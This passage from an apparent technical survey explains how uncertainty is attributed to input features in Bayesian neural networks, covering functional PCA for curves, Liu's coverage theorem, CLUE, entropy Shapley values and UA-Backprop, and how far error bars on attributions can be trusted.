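### The Sandia procedure for curves

Correlation is especially strong when the input is a curve, because neighbouring points are nearly equal. Goode, Ries and Zollweg (2020), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions for Functional Data Using Principal Component Analysis*, developed a procedure for this case at Sandia. Their curves record the changing brightness of an explosion on video, and the task is to infer characteristics of the explosive device. The procedure has four steps:

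1. Convert each curve into uncorrelated numbers by functional principal component analysis.
2. Train a network on those numbers instead of the original time points.
3. Compute the permutation importance of each number.
4. Plot the important components as curves, so that an expert can judge whether they make physical sense.

The first step writes curve $j$ as the average curve plus a weighted sum of standard shapes:

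$$x_j(t)=\mu(t)+\sum_k c_{jk}\,\psi_k(t)$$

The first shape $\psi_1$ accounts for as much of the variation between curves as possible, the second for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The scores $c_{jk}$ are the network's inputs.

Goode and colleagues simulated 10,000 curves of 1,000 points each and used a separate network to predict each of three device characteristics. The first component explained 94% of the variation and the first three together explained 99%, but the networks received all 1,000 components because one that explains little variation may still be useful for prediction. They shuffled each component ten times, and only the first four had noticeable importance.

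One characteristic affected the early brightness, the time of the first peak and whether there were three or four peaks. Components 1 and 2, which capture such differences, were important for predicting it. A second characteristic affected brightness throughout, and components 1 and 3 were important for predicting it. The third affected brightness and the timing of all the peaks, and the network relied mainly on component 2 to predict it. An expert confirmed that these were the right aspects of the curves.

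The procedure removes correlation, but not every kind of dependence. If $c_1$ has a standard normal distribution and $c_2=c_1^2-1$, the two are uncorrelated even though $c_1$ determines $c_2$, so shuffling either one still produces impossible curves. The components can also be hard to interpret. In the explosion data, the second component mixed brightness with the timing of the peaks. *An Explainable Pipeline for Machine Learning with Functional Data* (Goode, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the procedure that separates variation in height from variation in timing. The paper applies it to identifying explosive materials in CT scans and matching printed documents to inkjet printers.

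The original study used point-estimate networks. Its ten shuffles show how much the importance varies from shuffle to shuffle, but not whether another network that fits the data equally well would rely on the same components. The example in the *VEESA R Package*, the software for the later version, likewise shows variability across ten shuffles for a single random forest.

A BNN version would repeat the third step for every posterior draw. It could show, for instance, whether nearly all the networks use component 3 or only a few do, which a decision maker would want to know before relying on the expert's approval. With 100 draws, 1,000 components and ten shuffles of each, it would take a million passes through the test data. Shuffling only the first ten components would cut this to 10,000. The error bars would still leave out uncertainty about the shapes $\psi_k$, which are also estimated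 from a limited number of curves.

### Liu's coverage theorem

Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that credible intervals for one global importance score have the right coverage under certain conditions. The score is the integrated squared gradient, which averages the squared slope of the network's output over the $n$ training inputs:

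$$\psi_p(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_p}\right|^2$$

It involves no shuffling, so it has no explainer noise and needs no impossible inputs. But because it is a square, it is biased upward, as in the casting example. Suppose a feature has no effect and its slope, the same everywhere, has a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The true importance is 0, but the posterior mean of $\psi_p$ is 0.01 and its 95% interval runs from 0.00001 to 0.05. Such an interval excludes the true value for any feature without effect. Liu therefore subtracts an estimate $\eta_n$ of the bias, giving $\psi_p^c=\psi_p-\eta_n$.

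The theorem states that as $n$ grows, the posterior of the corrected score approaches a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\psi_p^c(f)-\hat\psi_p^c\big)\to\mathcal{N}\big(0,\,4\lVert H_pf_0\rVert_n^2\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the true function, $\hat\psi_p^c$ is an unbiased estimate of its importance score, and $H_p=D_p^\top D_p$, where $D_p$ takes the derivative with respect to feature $p$. The spread matches the sampling error of $\hat\psi_p^c$, so a 95% credible interval contains the true importance about 95% of the time in large samples. Liu also proved a joint version for all features, which matters because 100 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, would include at least one error 99.4% of the time.

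The result requires the network class to contain the true function, or come very close to it, and the noise to be Gaussian with a known level. The posterior must concentrate around the true function as data accumulate. The number of input features must stay fixed, and the network's width must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. A follow-up paper, *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (Deng, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), makes another condition explicit, that functions in the model class that are close together must also have similar slopes. Otherwise, two functions in the class could differ by $0.01\sin(1000x)$, which would make their predictions differ by at most 0.01 but their slopes by up to 10. The paper covers many kinds of model, but it treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain, so it does not apply to a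 full BNN.

The normal approximation also fails for features with no effect, because $H_pf_0=0$ makes their limiting variance zero. The theorem then implies that the interval shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but not that it contains zero 95% of the time. Liu keeps features whose intervals exclude zero, so the chance of keeping a useless feature depends on how often these intervals contain zero.

Liu used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to check the theory on simulated data with up to 2,000 cases and 200 features, five of which mattered. As the sample grew, the posterior became closer to normal and its standard deviation approached the theoretical value. These results support the theorem, but Liu did not count how often the intervals contained the true importance. The scores still converged, though more slowly, when the true function was outside the network class.

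A second simulation tested the selection rule. The score in the table is F1, which is 1 if a method selects all five relevant features and no others.

| Method | 25 features, 250 cases | 200 features, 250 cases | 200 features, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN credible intervals | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Linear model (lasso) with knockoffs | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Random forest with permutation test | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
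| Point-estimate network with sparsity penalty | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Knockoffs are artificial features that help control false selections. The BNN had no advantage with 25 features, but it was the best of the four methods with 200. The data came from a small neural network, which favours the BNN and the penalised network over the other two methods, but does not favour the BNN over the penalised network.

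The theorem applies to the exact posterior, and Liu notes that sampling from it can be infeasible for large datasets. Approximating it with a mean-field Gaussian can make the intervals too narrow, as it does for local attributions, even if all the theorem's conditions hold.

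## Which features make a prediction uncertain

An error bar on an attribution shows how much a feature's score could change under another plausible network. An engineer with an uncertain prediction may instead want to know which features of the casting make the prediction uncertain. Uncertainty attributions answer this by scoring each feature's contribution to a measure of the uncertainty, such as the variance or entropy of the prediction.

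The features that contribute most to a prediction's uncertainty can be the ones ranked lowest in an ordinary explanation. Suppose a linear model predicts how much a casting will shrink from its thickness and copper content, both measured relative to the average casting. After training, the weight for thickness is 0.5 ± 0.05. Copper content hardly varied in the training data, so its weight is much less certain, at 0 ± 0.5. The two weights are independent. For a casting 2 units above average in both features, thickness adds 1.0 to the prediction on average and 0.01 to its variance. Copper adds nothing to the prediction on average but adds 1.0 to its variance, which is 99% of the total.

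The same reversal can happen with aleatoric uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to $X$, although $Z$ alone determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction.

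### Gradients of the uncertainty

The simplest method differentiates the uncertainty instead of the prediction. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this separately for each kind of uncertainty. Let $\sigma_{\text{ep}}(x)$ be the standard deviation of the expected outcome across posterior draws. The epistemic sensitivity of feature $i$ is the average size of its slope over $N$ test cases:

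$$I_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\sigma_{\text{ep}}(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Replacing $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ with the square root of the average noise variance gives the aleatoric sensitivity. For the casting above, the slope of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ is 0.005 for thickness and 0.50 for copper, while the slope of the average prediction is 0.5 for thickness and 0 for copper.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the method on 500 artificial points from $y=7\sin(x_1)+3|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The feature $x_1$ determines the shape of the curve, and few points had high values of it. The feature $x_2$ affects only the noise. As expected, $x_1$ accounted for the epistemic sensitivity and $x_2$ for the aleatoric sensitivity.

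They then applied it to eight real datasets, where the true sources of uncertainty are unknown. In one, a network predicts the wear of a ship's gas turbine. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor had high epistemic sensitivity but almost no influence on the prediction, because each had the same value in every training case. The training data poorly determine the weights for a constant feature, as with the always-black corner pixels of the digit images. An ordinary importance ranking would put both features near the bottom, but an operator should watch them closely because any change in them would take the network outside the range of its training data.

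Gradients can also miss the most uncertain cases. If $p$ is the averaged probability of a defect, the slope of the total entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}=\ln\!\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p=0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so every feature gets a score of zero exactly where the entropy is highest.

### CLUE: a similar input with a confident prediction

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, ask instead what small, realistic change to the input would make the network confident. Following the gradient in a photograph tends to produce faint noise that lowers the entropy without looking like anything real. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), avoids this with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an input into a short code $z$, while the other, $\mu$, turns a code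 back into a realistic input. CLUE searches for the code that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=H\big(y\mid\mu(z)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\mu(z)-x_0\rVert_1$$

where $x_0$ is the original input. The search starts from the code for $x_0$ and takes at most 35 gradient steps. The explanation is the difference between $\mu(z)$ and $x_0$.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes changes to the input. Suppose the prediction for a casting has an entropy of 0.44, and a change of size 0.5 would lower it to 0.10. With $\lambda=0.5$ the objective falls from 0.44 to 0.35, so the changed image scores better under CLUE than the original. With $\lambda=1$ the objective would rise to 0.60.

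To test whether such changes remove real uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on each of five datasets and treated it as the true source of the data. They then trained a BNN on artificial cases generated by that model. They compared CLUE with methods including a single gradient step and U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with values predicted from the others. On a score that rewarded large reductions in uncertainty or error for small changes, CLUE and U-FIDO each won four of ten comparisons. CLUE was clearly better on images, while U-FIDO did well on data with few features.

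CLUE had a larger advantage in a user study. Participants saw one case the network was uncertain about beside one it was confident about, then predicted whether it would be confident about a third. Ten graduate students in machine learning were tested for each method, and each answered 18 questions about law-school or criminal-justice records. They were right 82% of the time with pairs from CLUE, 62% with pairs chosen by other people, 62% with random pairs and 53% with pairs from the gradient step. The students had therefore learned something about when the network is uncertain, but the study did not test whether this improved their decisions.

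CLUE depends heavily on its generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a small autoencoder, just encoding and decoding a digit lowered the entropy considerably, and the explanations highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce. An autoencoder trained mostly on sound castings might likewise erase a rare crack, whether or not the crack had made the network uncertain.

Several different changes to an input may also each reduce the uncertainty. In *δ-CLUE* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller search within a fixed distance of the original code and return a varied set of such changes. Their follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), adds a version that summarises the changes over many inputs, for people who want to audit a whole model.

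### Shapley values of entropy

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the payoff. In their experiments, the payoff of a set of features $S$ is the average entropy of the prediction when those features keep their values and the others vary:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[H(y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The scores add up to the difference between the entropy for this case and the average entropy, where the entropy can be total, aleatoric or epistemic. In the example with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$, suppose both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The score of $X$ is then always zero, and the score of $Z$ is $\ln z+1$. $Z$ makes the prediction less certain than usual at $z=0.9$, where its score is 0.89 nats, and more certain at $z=0.1$, where its score is −1.30 nats.

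Watson and colleagues define a second payoff, $H(y\mid x_S)$, which also includes the uncertainty from not knowing the other features. An engineer deciding which measurement to buy needs the score from this payoff. Suppose 4% of castings are defective, and an X-ray reading shows exactly which ones. With the reading, the prediction is certain for every casting, so the payoff in the formula above is always zero and the reading's score is zero. The second payoff gives the reading a score of −0.168 nats, because the reading reduces the entropy from 0.168 nats to zero.

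A global version can shuffle one feature among the test cases and average the absolute change in each case's entropy. Unlike ordinary permutation importance, this needs no true outcomes. The change in the average entropy can miss an important feature. If the entropy depends only on $Z$, shuffling $Z$ gives the same entropies to different cases, so their average doesn't change.

Watson and colleagues tested their method on a dataset they built, in which five features determine the average outcome and five others determine its noise. The Shapley values for the noise correctly clustered around zero for the first five features. In four real datasets, they added noise to one feature of the test cases, and that feature received large scores. Both experiments used boosted decision trees. The researchers also mapped the epistemic uncertainty of neural networks with dropout on pairs of similar digits.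 The upper loop of a 9 reduced the uncertainty between 4 and 9, which is plausible, but they checked these maps only by eye.

### Maps that divide the uncertainty among pixels

CLUE needs a new search for each image, and Shapley values need many runs of the network. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, developed a faster method, UA-Backprop, which passes the uncertainty backwards through the networks:

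1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. For total entropy, class $k$ gets $-\bar p_k\ln\bar p_k$, where $\bar p_k$ is its averaged probability. For aleatoric uncertainty, it gets the average of $-p_k\ln p_k$ over the draws. The difference is its epistemic share.
2. In each draw, pass each class's share to the logits, in proportions that come from the gradients of the softmax function and add up to one.
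3. For each logit, compute an ordinary gradient-based map of the pixels that affect it, and rescale the map so that it adds up to one.
4. Multiply each map by its logit's share, add up the maps for each draw and average over the draws:

$$M(x)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_k U_k^{(s)}M_k^{(s)}(x)$$

For the casting with defect probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, step 1 splits the epistemic uncertainty of 0.154 nats into 0.119 for "defective" and 0.035 for "sound".

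The pixel scores add up exactly to the uncertainty (the completeness property), but this follows from the rescaling in step 3 and would hold even if every pixel got the same score. More seriously, each map shows where one network's logit responds, not where the networks disagree. Suppose the linear function of thickness and copper were the logit for "defective". Thickness would contribute about 1.0 in every draw, while copper's contribution would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Thickness would have the larger contribution in magnitude in about two-thirds of the draws, so UA-Backprop could rank it first even though copper causes nearly all the disagreement.

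The main test used ensembles of five networks. It blurred the highest-scoring pixels in images with very uncertain predictions and measured how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. The largest reduction, averaged over four image datasets and two limits on the number of blurred pixels, was 61% for UA-Backprop, 58% for a version of integrated gradients based on blurring, and 39% for CLUE. Blurring is a poor test of CLUE, which looks for a different kind of change from blurring.

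In a second experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a small square in each image with the same area of another image, so they knew where the added uncertainty came from. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. The highest-scoring square in UA-Backprop's map matched the altered one in 26% of these images, compared with 23% for the next-best method. Checking only that square would therefore usually miss the alteration. However, UA-Backprop took only 0.46 seconds to process a small colour photograph, while CLUE took 18 seconds.

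*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) draws separate maps for missing and conflicting evidence. Its network, which is not a BNN, outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of $K$ classes, and the measure of missing evidence is $K/\sum_k(e_k+1)$. With two classes and no evidence, this measure is 1. With 50 units of evidence for each class, the evidence conflicts and the measure is 0.02. The predicted probability is 0.5 in both cases. The evidence amounts come from a single trained network, so the maps do not reflect disagreement between plausible networks.

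### Covariances between attributions

The spread of ordinary attributions across an ensemble can explain a prediction's uncertainty. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, found that predictive uncertainty comes mainly from single features and from interactions between pairs of features. They capture both with the covariance matrix of the attributions, where the diagonal entries belong to single features and the others to pairs. If the attributions have the completeness property, the entries add up to the variance of $f(x)-f(x')$ across the ensemble. A feature's diagonal entry is also the squared error bar on its attribution, so the same number measures both the feature's individual contribution to the predictive uncertainty and the uncertainty of its attribution.

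The diagonal alone can mislead when features vary together. In the earlier example, it makes thickness and cooling time both look like large sources of uncertainty, although the prediction is fairly certain. Summing each row of the matrix instead gives each feature a score of $1-0.95=0.05$, and these scores do sum to the prediction's variance of 0.10.

### Measures of quality that disagree

Most of these methods came with their own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller and colleagues propose a common set of eight measures for five properties. They apply the measures to the diagonal scores, using Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that switches off weights instead of units. The table gives some of the Monte Carlo dropout results for a network that predicts wine quality from 11 features.

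| Property and measure | LRP | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: uncertainty as top features are replaced (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Consistency: rank correlation between repeated runs | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Continuity: change in scores after small changes to the input (lower is better) | 24 | 26 | 4.5 | 510 |
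| Compactness: entropy of the scores (lower is better) | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance: rise in rank of a feature moved far from its usual values | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance: rank correlation with a linear approximation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

An explanation has conveyance, a new property, if known increases in uncertainty show up in the right features. Sampled Shapley values fail both conveyance measures and give a different ranking on every run, yet they have the best continuity. Their compactness score of 2.38 suggests why. The highest possible entropy for 11 features is $\ln 11=2.40$, so all the features had nearly equal scores. The variance probably came mostly from the explainer's own sampling noise. This noise is similar for every feature and barely changes with the input, so the scores are stable but don't show which features make a prediction uncertain.

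The measures also behaved differently on images of digits. When Schiller and colleagues inverted small patches, the altered pixels ranked lower under every method they tried, and they could not tell whether the attributions or the measure had failed. They also checked whether different attribution methods did well on the same inputs. For the correctness measure, the correlation between methods was 0.82 on the wine data but only 0.04 on the digits.

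The two kinds of conveyance measure were almost uncorrelated across inputs. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures are complementary, but at least one of them may instead be a poor measure of conveyance. Measuring correctness has a related problem, because replacing a feature with another value can create an unusual input and so add uncertainty. The comparison did not include CLUE, UA-Backprop or Shapley values of entropy, so it doesn't show which method in this section is best.

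### An example from lung-cancer screening

In the 2026 study of medical AI by Wang, Duell and colleagues, a network wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks had lung cancer, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. The feature "smoker" accounted for 0.48 of that score, sex for 0.24 and alcohol for 0.11. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough, and that a doctor would have to know how much the man smoked.

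The method in this example, egRUE, trains a decoder to reconstruct the patient's record from the features inside the network. It scores each feature by multiplying its reconstruction error by its relative importance for the prediction. A high score for "smoker" therefore means that the decoder reconstructed this entry badly and that the prediction relied on it. The score does not measure the value of collecting better information. The oncologist drew on medical knowledge to suggest that knowing the amount of smoking would help, and the example does not include a new prediction with that information.

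Five medical experts also assessed nine predictions about images of blood cells. When they had only the uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. The explanations then tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the experts reported more confidence in the wrong prediction in four of 15 answers. In all four, they said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. A sensible-looking explanation can thus make a wrong prediction more convincing. The study measured reported confidence, not diagnoses or patient outcomes.

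### Acting on an uncertainty attribution

The right response depends on the kind of uncertainty. When a feature has high aleatoric sensitivity, Depeweg and colleagues suggest looking for additional variables, because the feature may interact with an unmeasured one. In the power-plant data, for example, air temperature and pressure were the main sources of aleatoric uncertainty about electricity output, perhaps because the data lacked details of the combustion process. When a feature has high epistemic sensitivity, the remedy is to collect more training cases with unusual values of that feature, or to add safeguards that keep it within the range covered by the training data.

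Measuring the feature again reduces the uncertainty only if the recorded value may be wrong. In the opening example, the copper content is known exactly, and the uncertainty is about its weight in the model. A second measurement would leave the variance at 1.01, but shrinkage data from castings with unusual copper content would reduce it. Most BNNs treat their inputs as exact, so their uncertainty attributions don't reflect measurement error.

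Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to show a user. If epistemic uncertainty is high, their system withholds the explanation, because the network has too little data near the input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows the most similar training case with a different label. Otherwise, it shows feature-importance scores. They report that where aleatoric uncertainty was high, feature-importance scores were less stable and the contrasting cases were closer to the input. The contrasting cases are almost inevitably closer there, because ambiguous inputs lie where the classes overlap.

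There is some evidence that attributions can guide data collection and training. Schiller and colleagues report that Bley and colleagues used their scores to find underrepresented features, and that retraining on a more complete dataset then reduced the uncertainty. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used their maps to direct a network's attention during retraining on 500 to 4,000 images. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 48.8% to 51.4%, but maps from integrated gradients raised it to 50.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the new method.

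There is much less evidence about individual decisions. With half the data missing, the Shapley values of Watson and colleagues still ranked the features that affected the noise above the others with an AUROC of 0.68, but they did not then obtain the missing values to check whether predictions improved. Referring a case requires only an uncertainty score, and of this work, only the small blood-cell study tested whether an attribution helps the person who receives the case. A factory could test this by remeasuring the highest-scoring feature of some uncertain castings and a randomly chosen feature of others, then comparing the costs of the resulting decisions.

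## Whether the error bars on explanations can be trusted

An engineer can check an interval for a casting's shrinkage by measuring the casting, but no measurement gives the true attribution score for the casting's thickness. An interval for that score therefore has no coverage rate until someone decides which value it should contain.

### Three values an interval could cover

The candidates are the scores under the best network the model can represent, the process that generated the data, and a freshly trained network. In the earlier example, a straight line is fitted to 10,000 noisy cases of $y=x^2$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. For an input of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5, the true attribution is $0.81-0.25=0.56$. The best straight line has a slope of 1, so its attribution is 0.40, and the 95% credible interval is typically about $0.40\pm0.003$.

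Over many datasets, such intervals contain the best line's attribution about 93% of the time and the true attribution never. They contain the attribution of a line fitted to a fresh dataset about 79% of the time, because that line has a sampling error of its own. (Even for the best line, coverage falls short of 95%, since the curve makes the slope vary more between datasets than the model assumes.)

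How to test the error bars depends on what they are supposed to cover. If the target is the explanation the best network would give, one can approximate that network by training on a huge sample from a simulator. If the target is the data-generating process, the test requires a simulator whose formula is known. If the target is the explanation a fresh training run would give, the test needs only new data, so it is the only one of the three that works on real problems, provided there are enough cases to split.

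The right target depends on the user. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives the example of doctors who want to know which of a patient's attributes should affect the choice of a risky drug. They need each attribute's importance under the data-generating process. Someone auditing one deployed network needs that network's scores. This requires no posterior, because the network's weights are known and the only remaining uncertainty is the explainer's noise.

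Retraining can also mean training without the feature, as in LOCO. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) uses this as the reference importance for each of seven features. When features are correlated, this measure differs greatly from permutation importance. Suppose thickness and cooling time each have weight 1 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling thickness raises the squared error by 2. Retraining without thickness raises it by only 0.10, because cooling time carries most of the same information. Retraining without either feature raises it by 3.9. An interval for permutation importance that correctly contains 2 would therefore fail a test against the retraining value of 0.10.

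Some methods come with coverage guarantees. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves large-sample coverage for its intervals on conditional Shapley importances, and notes that two software packages provide no intervals with established coverage for theirs. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) has a guarantee for the Shapley value of a whole modality, such as the text or the image in a combined input. But conformal methods calibrate on previously computed scores. Their guarantee applies to the score the same procedure would give the next case, so they can't detect an error common to all the scores.

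### Bands that cover their own draws

In their general framework, Chen and colleagues tested coverage for power-grid explanations by comparing each method's maps with one another, not with any of these three targets. For Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, they drew 40 maps per recording from each method, built bands from 20 of them, and counted how often the scores in the other 20 fell inside. For the ensemble, they used the range of four networks as the band and tested the fifth against it.

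| Method | Nominal level | Expected coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50% | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90% | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| Laplace | 50% | 0.470 | 0.446 |
| Laplace | 90% | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| Ensemble, range of four | 60% | 0.600 | 0.601 |

The expected coverage is below the nominal level because there are only 20 draws. They divide the scale into 21 gaps, and a new draw is equally likely to fall into any of them. The band between the interpolated quartiles spans about 9.5 gaps, so its expected coverage is about 9.5/21, or 0.45.

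Dropout and the ensemble passed, and the Laplace approximation fell slightly short. Passing means that a band describes the sampler that produced it, so even a sampler with a badly wrong posterior would pass. Chen and colleagues state that they did not compare the bands with a true posterior explanation distribution.

In the model with two weights and one training case, mean-field error bars on the attributions are seven times too narrow. So a 90% mean-field interval contains 90% of new mean-field draws but only 18% of draws from the exact posterior.

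The known locations of the disturbances can't replace a true attribution either. They show where a voltage sag occurs, but not how much hiding it should change the predicted probability. Chen and colleagues conclude in the Laplace study that testing coverage requires reference attributions for the same target and on the same scale.

### Error bars set by tuning

The width of the Laplace bands in the general framework came largely from one tuned constant. Chen and colleagues gave the weights the precision matrix

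$$\Lambda=sF+\delta I$$

where $F$ is the diagonal Fisher matrix and $\delta=100$ corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Without adjustment, $s$ would be 1. They set it to $1.75\times10^{10}$, which is like counting every training recording 17.5 billion times. For a weight with a Fisher value of $10^{-6}$, this reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.0075.

They chose $s$ so that the confidence of the sampled predictions matched what they observed on validation data. They say the raw Fisher matrix underestimated the curvature, which left the posterior much too wide. The adjustment is reasonable for predictions, but a correction this large means that the training data and prior alone did not determine the error bars.

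The Laplace study kept $s$ at 1 and tuned the prior instead. For the last-layer version with full covariance, one selection rule gave a prior precision of 3.7 and another gave 1.2. Accuracy was 99.3% with both, but the mutual information was 0.249 nats with the first and 1.145 with the second. The choice of rule also reversed a conclusion about the explanations. The 5% map's relevance mass was significantly higher than the ordinary map's 0.641 under one rule (0.648) and significantly lower under the other (0.623).

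Calibrating the predictions' error bars on held-out data does not ensure that the attributions' error bars are right, because one can be too wide while the other is too narrow. In the two-weight example, halving the mean-field variances corrects the prediction's error bar at the training input, but the attributions' error bars go from seven times too narrow to ten times.

### Networks that the posterior leaves out

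Tuning the width of the approximation doesn't help if it misses a whole region of weight space. Suppose 90% of the posterior mass is on networks that recognise defects by texture and 10% is on networks that use shadows. A Gaussian around one texture network would give the shadows an attribution near zero with a narrow error bar, however many draws one took.

The usual way to reduce the risk of missing part of the posterior is to start chains from many separately initialized networks. If random starts reached each region in proportion to its posterior mass, an ensemble of five would still miss a region holding 10% of the mass 59% of the time, and an ensemble of 20 would miss it 12% of the time. Comparing attributions between chains as well as predictions gives a stricter convergence check, because networks can produce the same output while relying on different inputs, but it cannot reveal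 a region that every chain missed.

Last-layer posteriors also leave out networks because they keep the learned features fixed. Each logit map is then a weighted sum of the same maps, one for each feature. For example, if the earlier layers compute a single feature $h=2x_1+x_2$ and only its weight $v$ is uncertain, the attributions at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero are $2v$ and $v$. Every draw gives the first input exactly twice the score of the second, although a network with different earlier layers might reverse the order.

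A wide error band does not show that restricting a posterior to the last layer is harmless. The draws from the last-layer posterior with 1.145 nats of mutual information disagreed more than those from the full-network version, even though they all shared the same features. The restriction is less severe when the last layer is wide, because a wide layer has many features, and speed is a strong argument for last-layer posteriors.

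### Equally accurate networks

Many networks can reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. Researchers call the set of all models within some tolerance of the best one a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With $L$ for the average loss and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, it is

$$\{\,w:\ L(w)\le L_{\min}+\varepsilon\,\}$$

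A posterior differs in that it multiplies small differences in average loss by the number of cases. The Laplace study had 11,800 training recordings. If one network's average loss were 0.001 nats higher than another's, nobody would notice the difference in use. Over all the recordings, though, it adds up to 11.8 nats, so with equal prior densities, the worse network's posterior density is lower by a factor of more than 130,000.

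A linear model shows the effect on attributions. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the noise variance is 1, and there are 10,000 training cases. The 95% posterior interval for the first weight is about $\pm0.06$. If we accept any model whose squared error is at most 1% above the minimum, the first weight can move by $\pm0.32$ if the second compensates. More data would narrow the posterior interval but not the $\pm0.32$ range.

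If the likelihood is correct, the posterior is right to exclude the other models, since the data count against them. But if the model is wrong, or if many of the 10,000 cases are near-copies of one another, the likelihood overstates the evidence. The wider range is also the relevant one for a factory that expects to replace its network and wants to know whether the explanations will stay the same.

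### Choices outside the posterior

An attribution depends on more than the network's weights. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution method: what the absence of a feature means, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance between layers. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

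These differences can be much larger than the error bars. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=wx_1$, where $w$ is $1\pm0.02$, and the two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. For the input $(1,1)$, Shapley values that fill in absent features independently are $1\pm0.02$ for the first feature and exactly 0 for the second. Shapley values that account for the correlation are $0.525\pm0.011$ and $0.475\pm0.010$.

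The better remedy is to report the choices, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. Widening the error bars until they cover both results would be wrong, because the two methods measure different things and a combined interval would measure neither.

The prior and the architecture, by contrast, are assumptions about the world that may be false. In the two-weight example, doubling the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 doubles the error bar on each attribution, from 0.71 to 1.42, but leaves the standard deviation of the prediction at the training input at 0.10. More cases at $(1,1)$, however many, would barely change the attributions' error bars, because such data cannot separate the two weights. Reporting the error bars under several priors would at least show which ones depend mainly on the prior.

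### Statements about many features

An explanation usually makes a claim about several features at once, while most error bars apply to one feature at a time. If ten attributions are independent and each has a 90% interval, all ten intervals contain their targets only 35% of the time. With normal distributions, raising joint coverage to 90% requires widening each interval from $\pm1.64$ to $\pm2.56$ standard deviations.

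Complete maps make the correction simple. Each draw has a largest deviation of any feature from its mean, measured in that feature's standard deviations. The 90% quantile of these maxima gives the width of a joint band, which automatically accounts for correlations between features. Liu's coverage theorem also has a joint version, but a joint band from an approximate posterior has all the problems above.

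Ranking attributions also requires the complete maps. Suppose two attributions have means of 1.2 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 1. Their separate error bars are the same whatever their correlation, but the first attribution is larger in 54% of draws if the correlation is $-0.95$ and in 74% if it is 0.95.

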